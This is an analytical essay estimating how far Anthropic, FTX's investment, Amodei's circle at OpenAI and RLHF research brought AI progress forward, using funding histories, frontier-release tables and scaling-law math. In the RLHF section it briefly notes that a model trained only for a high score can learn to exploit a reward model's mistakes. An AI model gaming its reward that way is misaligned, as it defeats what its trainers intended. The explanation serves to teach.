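Twenty-one refusals don't prove that the money was out of reach, because a funding round needs only one lead investor. If every other firm had the same 1-in-22 chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one yes from 20 more pitches would have been

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{21}{22}\right)^{20} \approx 61\%$$

With 50 more pitches, Anthropic's chance of getting funded would have been about 90%. The real chance was probably lower, because firms that had never heard of GPT-3 would all have refused for the same reason.

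Other companies founded by former OpenAI staff better show what venture capitalists would fund at the time. Covariant, which makes software for warehouse robots, raised $80 million in July 2021, but it was four years old and already had customers. Adept is a closer match to Anthropic. David Luan, OpenAI's former vice-president of engineering, started it with two of the transformer's inventors, and it raised $65 million in April 2022. Cohere came out of Google's research circle rather than OpenAI's, but it was also building large language models, and it raised $40 million in September 2021. Ordinary venture firms led all three rounds. Adept's was about half the size of Anthropic's $124 million first round, and Cohere's was about a third.

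Investors paid very different prices for AI startups after ChatGPT, so those prices are weak evidence about funding in 2021. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product. That was twice what Safe Superintelligence raised in 2024.

Tallinn is therefore probably right that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic in some form, but it is much more doubtful that they would have supplied the same amount at a better price. If the founders had an 80% chance of replacing the first round within three months, and would otherwise have had to wait about 20 months, until investors rushed in after ChatGPT, the average delay would be a little over six months. With a 95% chance, it would be just under four months, and with a 50% chance, nearly a year.

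### What did FTX's $500 million change?

Bankman-Fried's round was much larger. Anthropic announced the $580 million raise on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Cohere had raised another $125 million that February, and Inflection, a new start-up from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, raised $225 million that spring. With Adept's $65 million, these three well-connected AI companies raised $415 million, less than FTX alone put into Anthropic.

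Anthropic said the money would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure". The round came to $14.5 million for each of its roughly 40 staff, so most of it was presumably meant for computers. The money can't have paid for much of the first Claude, which Anthropic trained in spring 2022, at about the time of the announcement. It mainly paid for more research, more staff and the 2023 models.

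Without FTX, Anthropic would have had $204 million from its first two rounds instead of $704 million. It could have tried to raise a venture round the size of Cohere's, or sought early investment from a cloud computing company, as OpenAI did from Microsoft in 2019. But any shortage of money would probably have ended soon after ChatGPT appeared. Google's investment became public in February 2023, nine months after the FTX round, and Spark Capital, an ordinary venture firm, led a round in May.

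Accounts of these later deals differ slightly. Clark's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* cites one source who said Google invested $400 million, rather than the usual figure of $300 million. Forbes says Dario Amodei raised $1.1 billion from billionaires before Spark invested. The two announced rounds total only $704 million, but adding $400 million from Google brings that to $1.104 billion, so Forbes may have included Google's money.

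Clark describes a "fervor" among venture capitalists for generative AI companies in early 2023, while Forbes says most traditional firms still shied away from Anthropic. Both could be right, since a firm could want to invest in generative AI but not want to spend billions on a company that seemed to be losing to OpenAI. Yasmin Razavi, the Spark partner who led the round, had to write two long memos to persuade her colleagues. Spark's $75 million share of the $450 million round was the largest cheque the firm had ever written.

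That September, Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic, eight times FTX's investment. About a week later, Anthropic was discussing another $2 billion with Google and others, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX’s $500 Million Investment in OpenAI Rival Offers Hope for Creditors*.

If FTX hadn't funded Anthropic, Google or Amazon might have stepped in sooner, but probably with no more than a modest deal for computing power. Anthropic would have had more reason to ask them for money, and by mid-2022 it had an impressive chatbot to show them. But Google had strong unreleased language models of its own and little reason to spend $500 million on another lab before ChatGPT alarmed it. Amazon needed a partner more than Google did, yet it didn't commit until ten months after ChatGPT's release.

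A nine-month shortage of money would also have delayed Anthropic by less than nine months, because the company would have kept working with what it had. It might even have released Claude sooner, since a release was an obvious way to raise money and a cloud company would have wanted something to sell. FTX's non-voting investment spared Anthropic some of that pressure for most of 2022. If that helped keep Claude off the market, FTX's money delayed Anthropic's first product while speeding up its research.

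### Who hurried whom in 2022?

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The commercial launch came on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

This is the best evidence that Anthropic held back. Releasing a good chatbot in the summer of 2022 might have started the AI boom a few months earlier. But without Anthropic there would have been no Claude to release, so holding it back could only have prevented a speed-up that Anthropic itself would have caused.

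Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders told staff in November to launch their own within weeks. An earlier New York Times article, Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), reported that OpenAI's executives feared rival companies would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready, but it did not single out Anthropic. It said ChatGPT came out 13 days after staff got their instructions.

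If OpenAI would otherwise have waited to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, rushing brought the launch forward by 104 days. Google also had an unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, so Anthropic wasn't the only rival OpenAI might have been rushing to beat. If Anthropic accounted for half of the rush, it brought the launch forward by about seven weeks.

Launching ChatGPT early brought forward the public's reaction and the rush of investment that followed. It didn't improve any model, because OpenAI already had the model behind ChatGPT and had finished training GPT-4 in August. The launch's effect on AI progress therefore depends on how much of that investment ChatGPT caused.

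Keeping a model private also does little to reassure a rival that expects it to come out any day. If Hao and Warzel are right, Anthropic affected the timing of ChatGPT just by having a chatbot. To avoid that, it would have had to convince OpenAI that it wasn't about to release one, and the two groups had parted on bad terms less than two years earlier.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

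Some of Anthropic's early backers believed the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier, meaning it wouldn't release models more capable than those its rivals already offered. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first round, got that impression from Dario Amodei. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell only the second-best, and let others release more capable models first. A critic of the company has reported that Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who joined the second round, came away with the same belief.

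For a while Anthropic behaved as they expected. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as more capable than any rival. Critics called this a broken promise. Several Anthropic employees replied in conversation that the supposed promise had never been an explicit commitment, but was more like the company's working priority at the time.

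No written promise has come to light. In its closest public statement, also from March 2023, Anthropic said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It warned in the same passage that too much caution would leave safety researchers stuck with models far behind the frontier. A reader could take this trade-off as support for either side.

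A few weeks later, in April 2023, TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's pitch to new investors. Anthropic was planning a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and it told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors paying for a billion-dollar training run are unlikely to have expected Anthropic to hold back the resulting model, although it could have built the model without being first to sell one.

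Three people are less likely to have misheard Amodei than one, and their accounts match how Anthropic acted until early 2024. The simplest explanation is that he described a real intention in terms that sounded firmer than he meant, and that the company later dropped it without telling the people who had relied on it. Less charitable explanations, such as deliberate vagueness towards people with money, also fit the facts.

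The dispute matters for speed in two ways. A lab that always releases second doesn't give its rivals a new score to beat, so the policy would have removed some of the competitive pressure on them. Some backers may also have invested only because they believed in it, though they couldn't enforce it. FTX's shares had no votes, and Tallinn had turned down a board seat.

### The frontier without Anthropic's models

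One way to see how far Anthropic has pushed the frontier is to delete its models and look at what remains. Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeps a table of the models that set a new record. For each record *i* that belongs to Anthropic, take the first model *j* from another company with at least the same score. With *S* for the score and *t* for the release date, the delay is

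$$\Delta_i = \min_{\,j \notin \text{Anthropic},\; S_j \ge S_i} t_j \;-\; t_i$$

The results for four of Anthropic's models are:

| Anthropic's model | Wait until another company reached its level |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | 40 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 84 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None (same day) |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 86 days |

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 86 days after Claude Fable 5.

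These delays don't add up over time, because once another company has passed Anthropic's score, the frontier is back where it would have been without Anthropic's models. By this estimate, Anthropic brought each of these four levels of capability forward by less than three months and made no difference to the levels that another company reached first.

The calculation assumes that everyone else would have released the same models on the same dates without Anthropic. That can't be right, because its rivals would have had one fewer competitor to beat. The two launches on the same day suggest that the companies were watching each other, and OpenAI may have finished GPT-5.3-Codex a few weeks sooner because it knew a new Claude was coming. If so, the true delay at that level is longer than the table shows.

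Without Anthropic, its staff would have worked somewhere else. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have helped build the next GPT, and OpenAI's models might have improved faster. Two labs that keep secrets from each other also repeat many of the same experiments, so one larger lab might have made more progress with the same people and chips. If so, an estimate that only removes Anthropic's models exaggerates what the company added, and the founders' departure could even have slowed the field for a year or two.

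Release dates also don't show how long a lab had a model before releasing it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If the February model was already about as capable as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's real lead over GPT-6 Astra was more than six months instead of 86 days.

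The shift model gives another rough estimate. Suppose safety-minded money let Anthropic start six months sooner, and that Anthropic and the reactions to it accounted for a fifth of the field's growth. If the field would have made up half the delay, the money moved AI progress forward by about two and a half weeks. If the share was a third instead of a fifth, the gain was a month. These figures leave out any extra effect from the hurried launch of ChatGPT. They also assume that the founders would have done nothing useful for AI capabilities while they waited for money, which probably overstates the speedup.

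### Has Anthropic slowed anyone down?

Supporters of safety-minded labs have long argued that such a lab could one day use its position at the frontier to slow everyone down. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. He published a second part on 30 November and revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

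Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits that they will make up some of the lost time.

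Anthropic has also stopped using any new frontier model for research on future models during the first 14 days after training, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before labs use it to help build its successor.

A delay at one lab holds back the frontier only for as long as that lab would have been ahead. If Anthropic had released each of the four models in the table 42 days late, the frontier would have been delayed by 40, 42, 0 and 42 days, or 31 days on average. A six-week delay could therefore slow progress by up to about a month if the next Claude would have set a record, but not if a rival gets there first. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than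 a few months apart, but that closeness also makes it easy for a rival to catch up during the delay.

The 14-day rule probably matters less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes their work 10% faster, two weeks without it would set them back about a day and a half. On the same assumption, a 90-day wait would set them back about nine days, but it would apply to every lab. That setback would be larger if models came to do most of the research.

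Tech Trenches doubts that the delay is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

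Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was speeding up when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing other labs how to go faster, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the figure is right, a six-week delay now holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago, but it only slightly reduces a much faster pace.

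Anthropic doesn't seem willing to go much further alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators by itself but thinks its other proposals must apply to the whole industry. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic had by then raised $141.1 billion. That is about 200 times what its first two rounds raised, and its investors expect a return.

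Anthropic's rivals have talked about limits more than they have delayed releases. UA.News reports that within hours of the second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people. But OpenAI had just released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

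So far there is no sign that the field has slowed. The training delay would not show yet, because a model whose pretraining moved from November to January would not have been public by now on either schedule. Amodei's call could have a much larger effect than Anthropic's own delay if Congress turns it into law. If every frontier lab had to wait 90 days, a rival could not use the delay to take the lead, at least within the United States. But Amodei also wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. A long slowdown in the United States alone could therefore let Chinese labs catch up.

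## Did safety-minded researchers bring large language models forward?

Several of Anthropic's founders had earlier worked at OpenAI, where they helped turn language models from a side project into the lab's main focus. That work may have sped up AI progress more than any grant or investment from safety-minded donors.

### What scaling a language model means

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Scaling the model means giving it more parameters, text and computing power while keeping the basic design.

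Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what scaling achieves. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With enough data, the loss *L* fell with the number of parameters *N* according to

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Going from the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of February 2019, to the 175 billion of GPT-3 should cut it by about 30%. Similar formulas held for data and computing power, while the shape of the network hardly mattered.

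The five per cent improvement per doubling was small but predictable, so a lab could estimate how well a model 100 times larger would predict text before paying to train it. The paper also recommended that a lab with ten times the computing power train a model about five times larger on almost twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

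*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. Its loss stayed close to the predicted curve. It could also do tasks it hadn't been specially trained for after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It answered 71% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, compared with 68% for a specialized system that could look up documents. On another set of questions, it scored 30%, compared with 45% for the same system.

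*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a 2021 workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that the models' abilities came merely from adding parameters and data.

### Who did what at OpenAI?

Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model in 2018, wasn't part of the safety-minded circle. Ilya Sutskever, his co-author and OpenAI's chief scientist, had wanted to scale neural networks for years. His later work on safety doesn't explain why he wanted larger models in 2018.

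Dario Amodei came to language models through safety research. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that he wanted a model good enough for people to discuss human values with it. His team was developing RLHF and needed something better than simple simulated robots to try it on. He and other safety researchers worked with Radford to train the larger and larger models that led to GPT-2.

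Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish then led the scaling-law research, with guidance from Amodei. Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, four of the paper's ten authors, later co-founded Anthropic.

The GPT-3 paper is unusually specific about who did what. Amodei "designed and led the research". Brown, Benjamin Mann and others built the large models and ran the training experiments. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Radford had first shown that language models could learn from examples in a prompt. The paper describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling and thanks two safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, for early discussions of scaling.

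If the safety-minded researchers had refused to take part, OpenAI would still have had the GPT design and two senior people who wanted to scale it up, but it would have lost the people who worked out how much to scale it and then led the largest training run. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted Amodei's plan would work and that some wanted to scale more gradually. But Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman supported him, and OpenAI's leaders might have chosen a large increase in scale without him.

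### Microsoft's billion and the ten thousand chips

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. By Hao's account, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, already favoured a deal, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. OpenAI's robots and video-game bots didn't excite him. He wanted a system that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. That April a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead.

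Digital Scholarship quotes a press account of a dinner after the demonstration at which Gates still doubted that large language models could work. He changed his mind only when GPT-4 got 59 out of 60 questions right on an advanced biology test. Gates had also stopped running Microsoft years before, so Nadella might have gone ahead without his approval. The demonstration probably made the investment somewhat more likely, but it's hard to believe that the investment depended entirely on it.

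The investment paid for a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics chips, according to a New Yorker passage that ArtsJournal reproduces. The chips were Nvidia V100s, and Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. At the time, people considered a training run on a few dozen chips large. The GPT-3 paper says only that OpenAI used part of a Microsoft cluster, so the final run may have needed fewer than ten thousand chips.

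GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Running at a quarter of their theoretical top speed, ten thousand V100 chips could do that in about 11 days, while fifty would take six years.

The best estimates of GPT-3's cost come from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing for the project, including failed attempts, cost $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million for the total. OpenAI's non-profit raised about $50 million from all its donors in 2018, so donations alone could hardly have paid for GPT-3 and everything else the lab was doing.

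### The case that nobody else would have done it

Hao rejects the idea that another company would soon have done the same. She points to companies that saw GPT-3 and still held back. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't act on this until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) asked for similar resources, but its leaders weren't interested. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought scaling alone would soon reach its limits.

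In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large models as one more research project. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team there would have received $1 billion for a technology without a clear idea of its final form and purpose. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies didn't put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. In her view, doing so earlier required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

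Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the safety community's support for AI labs, applied this argument to Amodei's circle in 2025. He argues that if they had refused to scale after seeing the first GPT, progress would have been slower and Microsoft might not have invested, in which case OpenAI could have run out of computing power. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years.

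Hao's evidence on budgets is strong, but her argument fits the much more expensive models that followed GPT-3 better than it fits GPT-3 itself. GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars, which Google could have spent without changing its strategy.

Ellen also claims that Google held back from training on copyrighted text and that nobody else was ready to train transformers on text at this scale. That seems wrong. In October 2019 Google released T5, an 11-billion-parameter model it had trained on text from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that includes a lot of copyrighted writing. The same archive supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Ellen's claim about Google's restraint is more plausible for pirated books, since T5's training didn't rely on them.

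### The case that somebody would have

Google invented the transformer design behind the GPT models, and companies other than OpenAI were quickly building larger versions before GPT-3 came out. Brown and colleagues list the record sizes of the previous two years, which rose from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. OpenAI built the models with 100 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft built the rest.

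The record size for a language model grew about elevenfold between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG a year later. At that pace, it would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in January 2021, eight months after GPT-3 came out. Measuring the pace from Google's 300-million-parameter BERT, released in October 2018, gives a delay of about six months instead.

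The pace might not have lasted, because each step cost more and the gains looked small. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, cites researchers who noticed that doubling the size of the largest models had improved results on a reading test by only 1.5%. They concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". Someone who trusted the scaling laws would have expected modest gains from one doubling, but might still have paid for seven more.

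But Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had noticed that scaling was predictable before OpenAI did. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that they found such patterns across several kinds of task in 2017. Baidu had plenty of money and computers, yet it didn't build a GPT-3. This suggests that knowing the pattern wasn't enough, and that somebody also had to bet a large part of a lab's resources on it. At OpenAI, Amodei was one of the people pushing hardest for that.

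The cost of training a model like GPT-3 also fell over time. By May 2022 Meta could train an equivalent model for about $1.7 million, a seventh of the original cost, mostly because of better chips. Even if no large company had been willing to risk the money in 2020, more and more groups would have been able to afford the experiment. But Meta also benefited from published methods and free software that GPT-3's success had encouraged, so without GPT-3 the cost would have fallen more slowly.

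### Do important inventions usually have several inventors?

If most inventions have several independent inventors, it matters less who builds one first. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases in which people independently made the same invention or discovery, according to Heleo. Technology writer Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison.

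Lists like this show that simultaneous invention happens but don't measure how common it is. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* summarizes Clancy's tentative answer as 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries, with perhaps an 8% chance that someone reinvents a given invention within a decade. Another estimate, from lawsuits over competing patents, is about 0.02% a year.

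*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), by contrast, found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiple discoveries. It analysed more than 40 million journal articles, looking for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. This result may be more relevant to large language models than the patent evidence is, because many people work on important problems and hardly anyone works on the average patent. Low rates of reinvention are also partly misleading, since researchers often drop a project once a rival publishes, and the second discovery never appears.

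None of these figures is specific to inventions that need a very large budget. Edison's rivals needed glass, wire and a pump. The people who could have built GPT-3 needed millions of dollars and a team that knew how to run thousands of chips. Suppose that each capable group has a 30% chance of making the attempt within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* groups does so is

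$$1 - 0.7^{n}$$

With 23 groups it is practically certain. With three it is 66%, and it is lower still if the same doubts deter all three.

One participant in the workshop on GPT-3 compared the model to a particle-accelerator experiment, which takes many people with different skills. Expensive discoveries in physics can be delayed for years. The United States cancelled its Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, and physicists didn't find the Higgs boson until 2012, at CERN. But GPT-3 cost a tiny fraction as much as either machine, and its cost was falling. A model like GPT-3 falls somewhere between the light bulb and the accelerator in how long it could have been delayed, and was probably closer to the light bulb by 2022.

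### How far behind were OpenAI's rivals?

The dates of similar models give a rough idea of how long the field would have waited. Each gap below is the time between OpenAI's announcement of a model and the rival's paper or launch, except where the table gives a training date.

| OpenAI's model | Nearest equivalent elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Nvidia's Megatron, September 2019 | 7 months |
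| | Google's T5, October 2019 | 8 months |
| | Microsoft's Turing-NLG, February 2020 | 12 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, in training until December 2020 | 7 months |
| | The same model, in DeepMind's paper of December 2021 | 18 months |
| | Google's FLAN, September 2021 | 15 months |
| | Yuan 1.0 from the Chinese firm Inspur, October 2021 | 16 months |
| | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
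| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's Bard and Baidu's Ernie Bot, March 2023 | 4 months |

The gap for ChatGPT is short partly because the models already existed. Google had described its chatbot LaMDA in a paper ten months before ChatGPT came out. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier for *Publication decisions for large language models* that ethical concerns were the main reason Google hadn't released it. Four months is therefore how long rivals took to launch a chatbot after ChatGPT frightened them, and without ChatGPT they might have waited much longer.

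The gaps for GPT-2 and GPT-3 probably understate the delay too, because the rivals could learn from OpenAI. Nvidia based Megatron on GPT-2. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind in October 2019 and, according to Hao, brought a memo arguing for larger language models. In Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Irving says that DeepMind started scaling up soon after he arrived, with alignment research in mind, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". So DeepMind's model, which came closest to GPT-3, may also owe something to a safety-minded researcher.

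Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. His estimate is a weighted average of three figures. The average trend in training compute implied that GPT-3 was 25 months early (weighted 30%). Adjusting for the most expensive models, which were well above that trend, reduced this to two months (50%). A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs toward large language models about a year early (20%). Cottier admits that his range should be wider, and the first two figures lie outside it.

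The likely delay depends on who would have refused to take part. If only Amodei's circle had refused, a model like GPT-3 would probably have come six months to a year later. Radford and Sutskever would have kept going in smaller steps, and the growth in other companies' models suggests a similar date. If nobody at OpenAI had scaled, a delay of one to two years seems more plausible. It could have been longer if Hao is right that executives needed to see a popular product first.

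If the field would later have made up half of the delay, Amodei's circle brought AI progress forward by about three to six months. This estimate is a guess that relies on other guesses, but it is several times larger than the generous estimate of five weeks for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. It also assumes that the circle would have done nothing else to advance AI capabilities.

One of Ellen's readers agreed that GPT-3 clearly shortened timelines but thought it was better for large models to arrive sooner. The reader argued that if companies had first scaled them up years later, on much better chips, progress would then have been faster and people would have had less time to study early systems. Ellen replied that the race after ChatGPT had sped up investment in chips. The reader agreed that AI chips were further along as a result but still preferred an early start.

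### Building the models and publishing the recipe

Building GPT-3 advanced OpenAI's own work and made ChatGPT possible. OpenAI could have built it without telling anyone how, and publishing the results mostly helped its rivals.

Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers for a model like GPT-3, but hadn't realized how useful it would be or how predictably it would improve with size. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work on larger language models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He also estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published the papers, another group would have taken six months to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws. These six months partly explain why rivals caught up as fast as the table shows, so they shouldn't be added to the gaps.

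The technical details mattered much less. Cottier estimates that publishing the settings for a GPT-3-like training run saves an imitator about 8% of the computing cost. OpenAI kept GPT-3's training code private, and Cottier thinks releasing it would have saved Meta two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer group with fewer experienced engineers, about two months. Leading labs would have gained little from the finished model's parameters, because they needed to train larger models of their own.

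The most valuable thing rivals learned about GPT-3's recipe was that it worked, which is very hard to keep secret while selling the product. Interest in GPT-3 grew rapidly after OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020 and people posted their experiments on Twitter. A short announcement with no technical details, followed by the same product, would probably have alerted rivals almost as well as the paper did.

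OpenAI delayed the paper, by about four months on Cottier's estimate, partly because of worries about speeding up advanced AI. A senior member of staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a delay of months "doesn't really count". By Cottier's figures, the delay mattered somewhat, because four months is two-thirds of the time he thinks news of GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind.

Publication also weakened Amodei's argument for moving fast. Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to scale as quickly as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have time to make the strongest models safe before less careful competitors caught up. If GPT-3 gave OpenAI a lead of about a year, and publishing shortened that lead by six months, OpenAI lost half the time Amodei wanted for safety work.

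## Did training from human feedback bring ChatGPT forward?

GPT-3 wrote fluently but often didn't do what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing prompts, while a version that OpenAI had trained with RLHF began the story.

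Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Critics therefore hold those researchers partly responsible for the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. RLHF made the chatbot better, but it probably brought AI progress forward by only a week or two.

### How RLHF works

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help make GPT-3 do what users wanted instead of predicting the next word. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised training.

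The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer *a* a score *r(a)*. It learns scores that make the contractors' choices likely under the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Chess ratings work similarly.

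In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. A model trained only for a high score can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty when the model drifted from its supervised starting point:

$$\text{objective} = r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

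Here *π(a)* is the probability that the model now gives answer *a*, *π*₀*(a)* is the probability before this last stage, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The last stage took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for success, such as the score in a video game. Nobody knows how to write one for "clean the table", let alone for human values, and a system trained on a slightly wrong formula may do something its designers never wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this problem to concerns about AI systems whose goals differ from ours, and proposed learning the goal from people's choices instead.

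The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI from human feedback in 2015. In his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical because human judgements were expensive. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would move on to its deeper flaws, such as what to do when a person can't tell whether an answer is good. Alec Radford helped him try it on a language model in mid-2017, but the results were too weak to pursue.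 Geoffrey Irving's team got it working on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and left OpenAI in early 2021, before his former colleagues finished InstructGPT.

### Ten billion dollars, converted into weeks

Christiano published the essay in January 2023, while ChatGPT was in the news every day. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially and that others would have adopted it once it was. He also thought that holding it back would only have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt.

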